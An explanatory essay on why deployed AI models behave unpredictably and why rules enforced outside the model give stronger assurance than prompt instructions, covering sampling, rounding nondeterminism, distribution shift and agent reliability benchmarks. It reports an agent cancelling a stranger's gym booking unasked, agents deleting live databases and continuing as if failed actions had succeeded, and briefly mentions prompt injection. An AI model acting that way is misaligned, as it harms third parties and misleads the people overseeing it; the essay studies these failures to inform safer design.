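# Why the behaviour of deployed AI models is hard to predict, and where to place guardrails

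## Models, systems and the two places to put a rule

A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that people use for tasks its developers never listed, such as drafting letters, answering a shop's customers or operating other software. The developers can measure how the model responds to the inputs they try, but they cannot work out from its design how it will respond to a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that how and why such models behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

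Companies still deploy these models, which means letting real users or other programs use them after training and testing. They also want to rule out some outcomes. For example, a shop whose support agent can issue refunds may want no refund above $100. It can put that limit in the instructions the model reads or in the payment service that moves the money. People call both "guardrails", a notion that the University of York's *New white paper* (2024) suggests may be too simple. The two placements give very different kinds of assurance because of how a model produces its output.

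### From probabilities to text

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the text "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Ordinary software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that token to the text and runs the model again. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the most probable one.

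Everything the model contributes to this loop is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each error. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road."

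Further rounds of training, called post-training, turn this into a usable assistant. In instruction tuning, the network learns to predict good responses to a large set of sample instructions, including refusals of illegal requests. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected by people or by another model, and raises the probability of the chosen one. A last round rewards the model for answers that software can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that post-training accounts for a growing share of the improvement in what models can do. All of these rounds work by shifting probabilities. A model refuses a request because post-training has made a refusal the likely continuation, not because a line of code forbids the alternative.

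### System prompts and tool calls

A developer who builds a product on a finished model usually steers it with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the user's text. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. A shop might write: "You are a support assistant. Never refund more than $100." These words enter the network as tokens in the same sequence as the customer's message.

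The model described so far can only produce text. An agent is a model in a loop with software that can act on what the model writes. Jurafsky and Martin describe the technical change as a single step in which the developer adds actions, such as a search or a calendar lookup, to the things the model can generate. The software carries out those actions. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." For the shop, one round goes like this.

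1. The shop's program sends the model the conversation, along with a description of the available tools, including one for refunds.
2. The model generates a tool call, a structured request that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount, say $80.
3. The program reads the request and passes it to the payment service, which moves the money.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, which writes the customer a confirmation or makes a further call.

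Software sits between step 2 and the money, and a developer can make that software refuse. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls the line between a model's decision and the resulting event the execution boundary, and regards it as the only place where enforcement is possible. The software at that boundary isn't always the developer's. Anthropic's own web search and code execution tools run on Anthropic's servers, usually before the developer's program sees any response, so the developer has no chance to step in.

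### Where the model ends

"Model" and "system" are loose words in everyday use, and sometimes in law. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent line between the two. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, which specifies how the parameters combine to turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and anything else the developer has connected. The system prompt, the temperature setting and any database the software consults are therefore outside the model. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are a borderline case, because some are themselves trained networks.

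ChatGPT is therefore a system, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, and so is the Claude that people use through an app. The distinction has already mattered in court. In a case described by Sun and colleagues, a Shanghai court in 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a Chinese app, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault as developers of the system, reasoning that components they had built around the model had elicited the content.

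The boundary between model and system also depends on the observer. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, note that an agent with its own guardrails can become one component of a larger system. For example, a payment company can treat the shop's whole support system the way the shop treats the model, as a source of requests that may be wrong.

### A rule inside and a rule at the boundary

An in-model guardrail is a rule enforced only by the model's own tendency to follow it. Developers can train the rule into the model or write it in the prompt. A system prompt is not part of the model in Sun and colleagues' sense, but a rule written there is still an in-model guardrail because it takes effect only through the network's response to the text.

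A customer might write three paragraphs about a ruined wedding and a $240 coat. The instruction "never refund more than $100" makes the model much more likely to refuse or offer $100, but it could still generate a refund request for $240. If the payment service pays every request it receives, the shop loses $240.

A boundary control is a check or limit that operates outside the model, where something enters or leaves it. In the shop's case, the payment service rejects any amount over $100. This is a deterministic check, meaning ordinary code that returns the same result for the same request every time. It rejects the $240 request whether a sad story, a forged instruction or an unlucky random number caused it.

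AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, bases its argument on nearly the same case. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a retailer's support agent that could issue refunds over the authorised limit, and concludes that the control must sit between the agent and its tools because the model's plan cannot be trusted. AWS sells a product that does this, but the reasoning has independent support. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces it to classical computer security and describes the case for in-prompt defences as probabilistic. The paper also reports that badly written checks outside the model let through many attacks that careful ones stopped, so moving a rule out of the model helps only to the extent that the code is correct.

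The payment check is also narrow. It doesn't assess whether a $60 refund is deserved, and it limits each refund rather than their sum. Nor does it stop the agent from promising a customer $240 in writing, which the shop would then have to deal with. A model that reads the complaint, the receipt and the returns policy can take such things into account, at least some of the time. This is the main advantage of putting rules, or good judgement more generally, inside the model.

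In a case from Australia, neither the model nor the booking service had a rule to stop an AI agent from cancelling someone else's reservation. Lu and Bengio recount press reports of a man who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. This moved the man from fourth place to third. He had not asked the agent to cancel anyone's place and told it to undo the change, but it could not. A one-line ownership check in the booking service would have stopped the cancellation. A model with a firmer tendency to leave other people's bookings alone would also have stopped it, though nobody could have said in advance how firm that tendency needed to be.

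### Three strengths of assurance

When a developer says that an agent "won't" issue a large refund, the word can carry claims of very different weight.

A guarantee holds for every input and every output under stated assumptions. The shop can guarantee that no single refund will exceed $100, whatever the model generates, provided that every refund passes through the payment service, the check on the amount is coded correctly and the agent cannot change it. Lee and Lee give a more formal example from networks in which organisations share data under agreed policies. They show that no sequence of actions available to an agent can publish a new policy. Their assumptions include that publishing is not one of those actions and that the agent cannot produce the approval publishing requires. They call the result "shallow by design" and warn that it does not solve the larger problem, since an agent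 can still draft something misleading that a human then approves.

A statistical bound is an upper estimate of how often a failure occurs in a given body of traffic. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 3,000 conversations sampled at random from the kind it will face, and the agent never requests more than $100. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p passes roughly 0.001. The shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, which still allows up to about a thousand bad requests in a million conversations. The bound holds only while the traffic resembles the sample. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that the rate at which models carried out suspect tool calls depended jointly on the wording of the instructions, the system prompt, the hosting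 service and the period of testing. On that evidence, a rate measured on one set of prompts is an estimate for those test conditions only.

A good track record gives even weaker assurance. The agent has run since spring and nobody has noticed an excessive refund, but that may be because no customer has pushed hard for one or because nobody has read the logs.

Lee and Lee compared a prompt instruction to withhold protected data fields with the same rule compiled into a constraint on the tool call. The fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases under the prompt and in 0 of 105 under the constraint. The prompt failed because an instruction to a model cannot keep data from reaching it. Taken as a random sample, zero failures in 105 would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. The mechanism supports a stronger claim than the count alone, because the constraint is code that acts on the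 named fields every time. It did not stop sensitive values outside those fields, which got through in 7 of 7 cases.

Claims of different strength can also look contradictory when they are compatible. The title *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) combines two such claims about language models. False output can be inevitable across all possible inputs and still occur very rarely.

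### Unpredictable does not mean random

An agent's behaviour would be hard to predict even without random sampling. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the random numbers used in sampling as one more input. With those numbers fixed and the lengths of input and output known, text generation becomes a deterministic function, so the same prompt gives the same response. Deployed systems often fall short of this for engineering reasons. If the shop achieved it, it could replay yesterday's conversations exactly, but it would be no better able to predict how the agent will handle tomorrow's first complaint.

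Many simple programs behave this way. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles any text into a fixed-length string of digits. Applying it to its own output a million times always gives the same result for the same starting text, yet nobody knows a way to find that result without doing the million steps. A trained network resembles such a program in its sensitivity. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) compares large networks to the weather, which is deterministic in theory and extremely responsive to small differences.

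*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that the token-by-token loop can carry out any computation that a computer can. If so, a classical result of computer science implies that no general method can predict, for every prompt, even whether the output would ever end. The result concerns loops with no limit on their length. Real products impose one, so in practice somebody can always run the model and look, but each run settles the question for only one input.

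Randomness does not rule out a guarantee. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but everybody knows it will not come up seven. Similarly, the payment check lets the shop know that some outcomes cannot happen, even though the agent's individual replies remain uncertain.

### What ordinary software has and a network lacks

Engineers make stronger claims about conventional software because they can compare a written specification of what the program should do with code that they can read. Cedar, for example, is a language for writing access rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", then gives a rule that permits a refund when the amount is less than 500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement, but the rule does not permit it. Anyone who reads both lines can find the discrepancy, identify which requests it affects and fix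 it with one character.

Most software is harder to check than a set of Cedar rules. Cedar leaves out loops so that a tool can turn the rules into a mathematical formula and test it against all possible requests at once. AWS argues that general-purpose languages such as Python are too difficult to analyse this way. A guarantee that covers every request is therefore possible only when the code is kept simple enough to analyse.

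With a trained network, neither half of the comparison exists. ISACA's *Securing AI applications with dual plane architecture* contrasts traditional systems, whose developers define the rules, with models, which build their own from training data. Developers do write down how they want a model to behave, but a mass of examples shapes its parameters, and those examples are not a specification. In one pair of responses in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred response falsely claims that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the United States. The training method allows this because the preferred response need only be better than the rejected one.

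No one can find the rule by reading the model's parameters, either. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, have traced some pieces of grammar, such as parts of a network that link a verb to its object. But the model's 405 billion parameters don't contain a line that reads "amount less than or equal to 100". The payment service does have such a line. Its job is also easier, because its input is a single number, while the model's is anything a customer can type.

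## Why the inputs to a deployed model cannot be listed in advance

Even a short message to the shop's support agent could be worded in an enormous number of ways. If the model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, a message of 20 tokens, roughly 15 English words, has 100,000 possibilities at each position. That makes 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different messages.

Nearly all possible 20-token messages are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to list. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. At that rate, people would need about 100 million years to send each sensible message once.

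### Why size does not settle the matter

A pocket calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers also has about 10²⁰ possible inputs, but its engineers know the rule for addition that they built in. They can test a few sums, including some with a lot of carrying, and rely on the rule for the rest. The $100 refund limit can be tested the same way. Tests at $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 cover most of its behaviour, because the code treats all amounts on the same side of the limit alike.

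Nobody can read such a rule out of a trained network, so a test result carries over to an untested input only if the model happens to treat it like the tested one. The tester has to guess whether it will. Say the shop has tested "My coat arrived torn, can I have my money back?" The result probably covers the same message about a jacket, but it may not cover a message in Portuguese with a lawyer's letter attached. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the data that developers use to train good behaviour as a sparse sample of an effectively unbounded space of interactions. The same is true of test data. In practice, the usefulness of a test depends on how closely real inputs resemble the tested ones, which depends on who writes them.

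### Who supplies the inputs in one agent run

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to refund a coat that arrived late and torn. The model may read material from seven sources before the agent resolves the request.

| Source | What it adds in this run | Who determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system prompt and the descriptions of the tools | The shop, in advance |
| User | The complaint and the answers to follow-up questions | The customer |
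| Uploaded files | A photo of the tear and a receipt | The customer, or whoever issued the receipt |
| Web pages | The courier's tracking page | The courier |
| Tool results | The order record from the shop's database | Software, using data that staff and customers typed |
| Stored memory | A note from an earlier chat that the customer prefers store credit | The model, in an earlier run |
| Other agents | A message from the courier's claims agent | Another company's model |

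When the shop tests the model, it has the exact wording of only the first row, and even that row changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI occasionally updates ChatGPT's system prompt and the parameters of its models. Some of the material in the other rows may come from people who want to steer the model, which is known as prompt injection.

Each tool that a developer connects to a model adds another channel for input. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. In that time, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, grew from 27% to 65% of use. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. A tool that looks up a shop's orders returns records in a known format, but a browser returns whatever is on the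 page. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures do not measure how often agents called each tool.

### How outputs become inputs

As in the shop's refund loop, an agent's own output goes back into the model along with the tool results, and this text piles up quickly. ReAct, an agent design tested in *AgentX* (2025), keeps all of it in one message history. In one run reported in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 processed 7.4 million new tokens and re-read about 750 million from its history.

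The model therefore helps create its own inputs. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order by surname instead of order number, and the database returns two orders, one of them from a different customer. Every later step starts from text that contains another customer's address. No tester wrote that text, and it would not exist if the software had drawn a different token a few steps earlier. If an agent has three reasonable options at each of ten steps, one opening message can lead to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different histories. A tester who replays the message a hundred times will see at most a hundred of them.

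The software around the model also affects how much outside text the model receives. On the web-search tasks in *AgentX*, ReAct agents made 9.9 page-fetching calls on average, while the paper's own design made 3.9.

Roboticists have long dealt with small deviations that add up until a machine is somewhere it should not be. Ramnauth and colleagues apply this idea to conversations. A model acting as a tutor may start at the right level and drift over many turns towards explanations that are too advanced. Each reply can look acceptable by itself, so a test that grades single replies would miss the drift.

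Agent runs now account for a large share of the text that models process. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's token use. Responses that ended in a tool call accounted for 0.3% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 8.5% in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026. Their share of requests is probably lower, because agent requests are long. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent requests averaged about 48,000 tokens, of which a customer may have typed 50, compared with an average of about 9,500 tokens for requests that involved neither agent tasks nor coding.

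### What usage studies show

The companies that run the models have the best evidence on real inputs, and they usually have another model sort the conversations so that no employee reads them. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and classified one message from each. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up about 77% of use. Within a year, however, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%. The sample excludes business accounts, under-18s, logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

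Finer categories reveal a long tail, with a few common uses and a great many rare ones. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, its consumer product. The ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and the others averaged about one conversation in 4,000 each. When Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations in February 2026, the top ten's share had dropped to 19%. Some coding work had moved to the company's developer interface, and more casual users had signed up. On the developer interface, the top ten tasks instead rose from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33%.

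Researchers disagree about whether individuals change how they use these products. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through part of 2024 and found that they barely changed how they used it. Overall traffic did change, mainly because new users behaved differently. Chatterji and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the falling share of work messages on ChatGPT mainly to changes among existing users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks.

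These findings conflict partly because they use different measures. OpenAI's count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the different purposes and subjects in each quarter of a person's history, and found that these fell by roughly 10–30%. Both results can hold for someone who settles into a few habits but occasionally tries something new. The disagreement about existing users still looks real, and may reflect differences in the products and years studied. It matters to developers because, if habits persist, tests based on last year's customers stay useful as long as the customers stay the same.

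### How WildChat was gathered, and whom it leaves out

Outside researchers cannot sample private conversations, so many rely on public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a widely used collection called *WildChat*. They put two free chatbots, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to let the team collect and publish what they wrote. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, the team gathered just over 1 million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 internet addresses.

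Zhao and colleagues expect that most of these visitors had ties to IT, and note that people had shared the link on Reddit. They also suspect that anonymity attracted users who wanted to write things they would avoid writing under their own names. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests other possible reasons for using a free chatbot without a login, such as having a low income or living in a country that bans ChatGPT.

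The mix of conversations in WildChat is unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the least active users of WildChat and Copilot, and found that creative writing made up 21.6% of these users' conversations in WildChat but 3.5% in Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. In a later, larger release of WildChat, they also found large numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which appeared to have been sent by programs.

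WildChat leaves out everyone who refused to have their conversations published, which probably removes many conversations about medical, legal and company matters. It also contains little that resembles an agent run. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that about 67% of their sample had at most two user messages and that 3% contained only a greeting. They nevertheless found the data a rough guide to how often newer models misbehave in ordinary chat. Other public collections also have gaps. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects prompts, notes that its data lacks images and sound and may be biased in which prompts people submit.

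### How traffic moves away from the tests

Distribution shift means that inputs in deployment differ in kind or frequency from those used in training or testing. Developers get more warning of some shifts than of others.

New users bring their own languages and habits. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, according to OpenAI. Anthropic found that newer Claude users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas, while longer-standing users more often wanted help with AI research and revising manuscripts. A developer can see new groups of users in the logs only after they have started to arrive.

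Existing users also find new tasks. In the three months to February 2026, the share of traffic on Anthropic's developer interface for automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled, as did the share for sales outreach. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no say in these new uses, because other companies build the products that run on it.

New tools almost immediately change what people ask for. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests involving images and other media spiked in April 2025, after OpenAI improved ChatGPT's image generation. The spike faded, but their share settled at just over 7%, up from 2% a year earlier. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise, to 7.8%, after a new image tool in April 2026. The developer chooses when to release a tool and can test it first, but still has to guess what people will do with it.

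World events can change what people ask a model, even when the product and its users stay the same. Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions from the United States were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They fell sharply on 16 April. Developers can prepare for a filing deadline because they know its date, but they can't prepare in the same way for an unscheduled event such as a postal strike.

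A postal strike could raise the agent's error rate even if every customer sent a familiar kind of message. Suppose the agent mishandles 1 in 10,000 ordinary returns but 1 in 100 complaints about lost parcels, and lost parcels make up 1% of conversations. It then gets about 2 conversations in 10,000 wrong. If the strike pushes lost parcels to 20% of conversations, that rises to about 21 in 10,000, with the same model and the same instructions. The shop could have calculated this in advance from separate failure rates for returns and lost parcels, but it cannot do so for a kind of message that its tests never included.

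### The objection that most traffic is ordinary

There is good evidence that most people ask for much the same things. Almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in earlier samples, and OpenAI (2026) describes ChatGPT use in the first quarter of 2026 as increasingly made up of recurring tasks. The shop can estimate the average quality of its agent's replies fairly well from a few thousand recent conversations, and rare requests will hardly affect the estimate.

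But these categories are broad. A label such as "answering customers' questions" would cover the torn coat, a forged receipt and the stranger's address. A familiar task can still include text the model has never processed.

Averages are also a poor guide when one rare case can do serious harm. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains a combination of circumstances that leads the agent to send out other customers' records. A random test of 3,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of including such a case, while a million real conversations would contain about ten. Ten bad replies about sizing would hardly matter. But Stein cites incidents in which agents in real use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and one such event can outweigh many good replies. Testers can search for such cases deliberately instead of relying on random samples, but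 only if they think of them first.

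## Why the same request can produce different behaviour

Suppose two customers send the shop's agent the same complaint about a $240 coat, word for word. The agent offers one of them $100 and requests a full refund for the other. Random sampling is the most familiar cause of such differences, but switching it off does not make a deployed model fully repeatable. Even a repeatable model could respond differently to a third customer who worded the same complaint another way.

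### Sampling and temperature

Suppose a single token determines whether the agent offers $100 or requests a $240 refund. The model gives a probability of 0.98 to the token that begins the offer and 0.02 to the one that begins the refund request. If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, about one in 50 customers who send this exact message will trigger the refund request.

Temperature changes those odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which cuts the chance of the $240 request to about 0.0004, or one customer in 2,400. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. A separate setting, top-p, restricts sampling to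 the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, only the $100 offer would remain.

Developers often keep some randomness because it can improve a model's output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, and that models do better at mathematics when they sample several solutions and take the most common answer. Other developers have no choice because they use reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and whose temperature users cannot set (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

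A temperature of zero removes the one-in-50 refund for this message, but if another customer's wording raises the probability of the $240 request to 0.51, the agent will make that request every time it receives that wording.

### Variation at temperature zero

With no random choice left, the same text should always produce the same reply. It often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a two-line example:

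```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

Both lines add the same three numbers. The 0.1 disappears in the first line because a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits rounds 10²⁰ + 0.1 to 10²⁰. The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. When the lab added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

These rounding differences rarely change the reply, because the most probable token usually has a clear lead. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical shift puts "butter" ahead, and the model then generates the rest of the reply from a different text.

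Thinking Machines Lab points out that a large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data on a graphics processor (GPU), gives exactly the same result each time. For language models, it therefore rejects the common explanation that the order of addition changes because the GPU's many cores finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

According to the lab, the main cause is variation in how many requests other users are sending. A provider's server saves time by processing many requests together in a batch. Each core can handle whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The shop's customer may therefore get a different reply at a busy hour than at a quiet one. Most serving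 software lacks batch invariance, the property that each request gets the same result whatever the size of the batch.

The lab tested the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

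The fix made the model slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the lab's improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after further engineering, and recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

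Numerical variation can change whether a model's answer is correct. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models, using greedy decoding, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with about 1 point on a larger set of problems. The length of its answers to the competition problems also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

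The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less, by under 2 points on the competition problems. Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change the output, and Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties between candidate tokens were common in it. The variation almost vanished when they ran the models' arithmetic in a 32-bit format instead of the usual 16-bit one, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

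Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from this paper as an example of the explanation it rejects. The dispute is about why the order of addition changes and does not affect the paper's measurements. For the shop, this means that moving to a different type of GPU can change the agent's behaviour even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Real customers seldom send identical messages, so how the agent handles different wordings matters more to the shop than how it handles exact repeats. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the effect of different wordings on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask for things such as refunds and booking changes, and software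 compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

For each task, a model generated five rewordings in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census, and a reworded version reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The team then divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the score at 1.

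The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.76 to 0.96, averaged over τ-bench and GAIA. The newest models scored modestly higher than older ones. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On an open-ended question, the same misreading can lead to an entirely different web search.

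These scores may understate how much wording matters, because they compare averages. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks as originally worded, and a different set of 70 when the tasks are reworded. It would get a perfect score, even though the rewording changed the result on up to 60 tasks.

The paper also contrasts this sensitivity with how well agents cope with technical faults such as timeouts, for which most models scored close to 1. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the test's own software retried each failed call up to three times. The test introduced a fault in 20% of calls, but under the published settings only about 2% of calls would have ended in a lasting failure.

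### How small differences grow over a long run

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, a 200-step run succeeds about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step run about 37%. To succeed in 99% of 200-step runs, the agent would need to get 99.995% of its steps right.

Runs of this length are now normal in programming. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks chosen for difficulty in large codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps, and GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33.

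However, longer runs did not score noticeably worse. Within each model, the correlation between the number of steps and the score was between −0.15 and +0.17. One likely reason is that a programming agent can test its work and fix mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always ruin the task. Some long runs may be mostly this kind of checking. The study also excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, which removed some of the longest runs.

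In customer service, mistakes may be harder to repair. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and processing refunds. In about 80% of a model's failures, on average, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. An early mistake can then spoil every later step, which the formula for independent steps does not capture. Rabanser and colleagues list how quickly errors build up over long runs as an open research question.

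### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Benchmarks that repeat each task can report how often an agent succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent tries has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.1⁵) and a 59% chance of succeeding every time (0.9⁵).

The right figure depends on who checks the work. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best needs only one to succeed. The shop's agent gets one attempt at each customer's refund, so it has to succeed every time.

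The arithmetic assumes the same 90% chance on every task. An agent that always solved nine tasks in ten and always failed the tenth would score 90% on both measures. Results on recent benchmarks fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* repeated each task eight times, Li and colleagues 20 times, and Vrdoljak and colleagues five times.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success | At least once | Every time |
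|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 89% | 11% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues, 5 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 47% | 9% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues, 5 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 36% | 15% |

Success tends to cluster on particular tasks. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks, but it actually did so on 47.5%. The shop could use such results to decide which kinds of request to give the agent. Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, because the benchmark fixes only the opening message and another model writes the customer's later replies, which can vary.

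Consistency also depends on the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more of the programming tasks than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but at far fewer of the audit tasks. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data analysis, gave GPT-6 Astra ten attempts at each task in a small set. On the tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, its success barely varied between attempts. Two weaker models varied widely on the same tasks.

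### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to separate reliability from average accuracy. They ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible. The models they tested date from March 2024 to May 2026.

Their measure of consistency starts from p, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The consistency score is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent. This is why the least accurate agent in the tracker, with 17% accuracy, scores 0.80.

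An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in this formula that reduced the score to zero for every task without a unanimous result, so consistency scores from the early preprint are too low. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the team corrected both the paper and the tracker.

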